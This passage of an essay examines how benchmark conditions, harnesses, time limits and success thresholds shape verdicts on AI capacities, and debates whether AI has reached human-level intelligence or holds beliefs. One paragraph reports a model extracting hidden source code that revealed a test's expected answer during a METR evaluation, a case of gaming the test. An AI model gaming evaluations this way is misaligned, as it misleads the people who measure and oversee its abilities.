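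The second mistake is to deny that a machine has a capacity just because it works differently from a person. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that they had trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. The network treated the numbers as rotations of a circle and combined the angles. People don't usually add this way, but it is a good method. An unfamiliar method is a reason to doubt that a machine has the capacity only if it works on the test but fails on other problems of the same kind.

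Tests can also make a machine look better than it is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was counted. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such a success is evidence that the model can find weaknesses in software, but not that it can do the task. We need to know how a machine completed a task to decide which capacity its performance shows.

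### How the conditions change the verdict

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). The second harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of what has happened so far.

Which score is right depends on what we are comparing. To compare Astra with another model, we should use the standard harness for both. But a harness is also software, so if the question is whether a digital computer can learn an unfamiliar game, it doesn't matter which part of the software keeps the notes, as long as nobody has put the solutions to the games in it. People also use working memory when they play.

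ARC-AGI-3 divides a human standard for the number of actions by the number a player takes and squares the result, so a model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the standard scores only 25%. Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the standard. That would be a much smaller difference from people than failing to finish a third of the games.

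| Test | One condition | Another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness: 62.7% | Provider's harness: 99.9% |
| Astra's time horizon | Without written reasoning: probably 15 to 40 minutes | With it: about a working week |
| GPT-4.5 in a five-minute Turing test | No character to play: judged human 36% of the time | Told to play a shy young person: 73% |
| AI agents and experts on research problems, 2024 | Two hours: agents scored four times as high | 32 hours: experts scored twice as high |

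The figure without written reasoning comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference isn't surprising. Most people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and we usually say that they can multiply. The Turing test results are from a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. Adding a paragraph of instructions, with no change to the network, was enough to take GPT-4.5 from usually being judged the machine to usually being judged the person.

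A time limit can also make people look worse. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool image-recognition networks and flashed them at people for about a fifteenth of a second. The people made more of the networks' mistakes, which they could easily have avoided with a longer look.

In the 2024 research test, the agents did better than the experts when time was short but worse when there was plenty of it. METR has since found a similar pattern with money. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The best models were better value than people on budgets up to about $3,300 but worse value above that, so testing only with small budgets would make the models look like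 better researchers.

### Succeeding half the time

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. METR gets both figures by fitting a curve to the model's results. We can write the curve as

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)*ᵏ*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *T* is the 50% horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *T* at 289 minutes, *k* has to be about 0.58 to make *p* equal 80% at 27 minutes. The same curve puts the 95% horizon at just under two minutes and the 99% horizon at about seven seconds.

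The last two figures shouldn't be taken literally because, as Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, there are no data at 95% or 99%. Also, if one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, even a perfect programmer will seem to fail 1% of the time. But Marcus is right that a 50% standard is a poor measure of reliability, which he considers the main problem with this kind of AI. Newer models do better by the stricter 80% standard. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as 4 hours.

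A model that averages 50% on a set of tasks might always succeed at half of them and never at the others, or it might succeed half the time at each. In the first case, it has a dependable capacity for some kinds of work and none for the rest. We have to repeat the tasks to find out which is true. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question was equally hard for it, it was right about 91% of the time, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. But it might also have answered 62.5% of the questions correctly every time and always failed on the rest.

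The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that long tasks may be hard mostly because they provide more chances to make a mistake. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.3% of the time will finish the job about half the time. On this theory, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure was 27 minutes, which suggests that occasional mistakes are only part of the explanation, and that there were some fairly short tasks the model couldn't do.

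A system that succeeds only half the time may still have the capacity being tested. Its success rate matters less than how that rate compares with what somebody without the capacity would score. A good baseball player gets a hit in about 30% of his official at-bats, and nobody doubts that he can hit, but a student who gets half the answers right on a true-or-false test may have done so by guessing and know nothing. Nobody writes a working program by luck, so a model that does it half the time has some ability to program.

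METR's human testers, who can program, also failed some of the tasks, so failing a task doesn't show that a person or a model can't program. METR estimates how long each task takes using only the testers who succeeded. Nathan Witkin says in *Against the METR graph* that the testers were a very small and biased sample. It would be unfair to compare a model's average with the best human performance, or to excuse the testers' failures as tiredness while treating the model's as proof that it doesn't understand.

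A system can have a capacity without being dependable enough for a job. A pilot who landed safely 80% of the time would know how to land a plane, but no airline would employ her. A model's errors come from what the network has learned, and often from the task, rather than from faulty chips. Naam estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, far below their horizons on METR's tests. This is partly because METR times generally skilled people, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes METR's testers four hours might take an expert 24 minutes.

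### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They argue that AI already has human-level general intelligence, which they define as competence in many areas with enough depth in each, and that we should judge it by the same sort of evidence we use for people. They deny that general intelligence requires perfection, knowledge of everything, similarity to humans or superhuman ability, because no person could meet such standards. Language models converse, prove theorems, write programs and give useful advice on law and medicine, which is a wider range than most people can manage.

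Later results have strengthened the argument for mathematics and programming. Its obvious weakness is that "many areas" leaves out those where the machines do badly. A person who had written a doctoral thesis but couldn't learn to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen would be very unusual. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't need a body, and completely paralysed people can indeed still think and plan. But they usually remember last week and learn from it, so the machines' lack of lasting learning is a better objection than their lack of a body.

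Some critics define intelligence differently. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this definition, a system trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes might be very skilled without being very intelligent. Chen and colleagues judge a system's skills regardless of how it acquired them, so they and Chollet can accept all the same test scores and still disagree about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. Van Rooij and her colleagues, who call current systems decoys, would add that success on tests is poor evidence of intelligence under either definition.

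We can ask about one capacity at a time without settling what intelligence is. The evidence suggests that AI systems can solve hard mathematical problems and write long programs, though not dependably. It also suggests that they cannot yet exercise research judgment or learn on the job. The evidence on housework is weak and becoming outdated.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Chen and colleagues in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that systems like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They don't begin with a theory of mind or with the details of how the network works. They begin with ordinary observations and add links between mental states that most of us accept:

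1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions.
2. Something that answers questions knows things, and whatever knows things has beliefs.
3. Something that makes suggestions acts, and whatever acts has intentions.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

They treat its behaviour as evidence of these states but, unlike Pelczar, they don't claim that the states consist in dispositions to behave. They also leave consciousness out of the argument. They answer critics who point to invented facts and bad plans by saying that people also misremember and plan badly, yet we don't conclude that people have no beliefs.

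Their reply about mistakes is fair, and it applies the same standard that we applied to the programmers. The first two steps are less secure. A cash machine answers when you ask for your balance, but few people would say that it believes you have £40. Cappelen and Dever could say that it answers only in a loose sense, because it can't explain the figure, correct a misunderstanding or talk about anything else. But then the conclusion depends on the range and flexibility of the answers, and we have to test how far these go. Searle would object that even unlimited flexibility is no evidence of belief in something that only runs a program. Someone who isn't convinced by the Chinese room has good reason to say that a model knows some mathematics if it can explain a proof, find the mistake in a faulty version and apply the idea to a new problem, though there is much less evidence that it wants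 anything.
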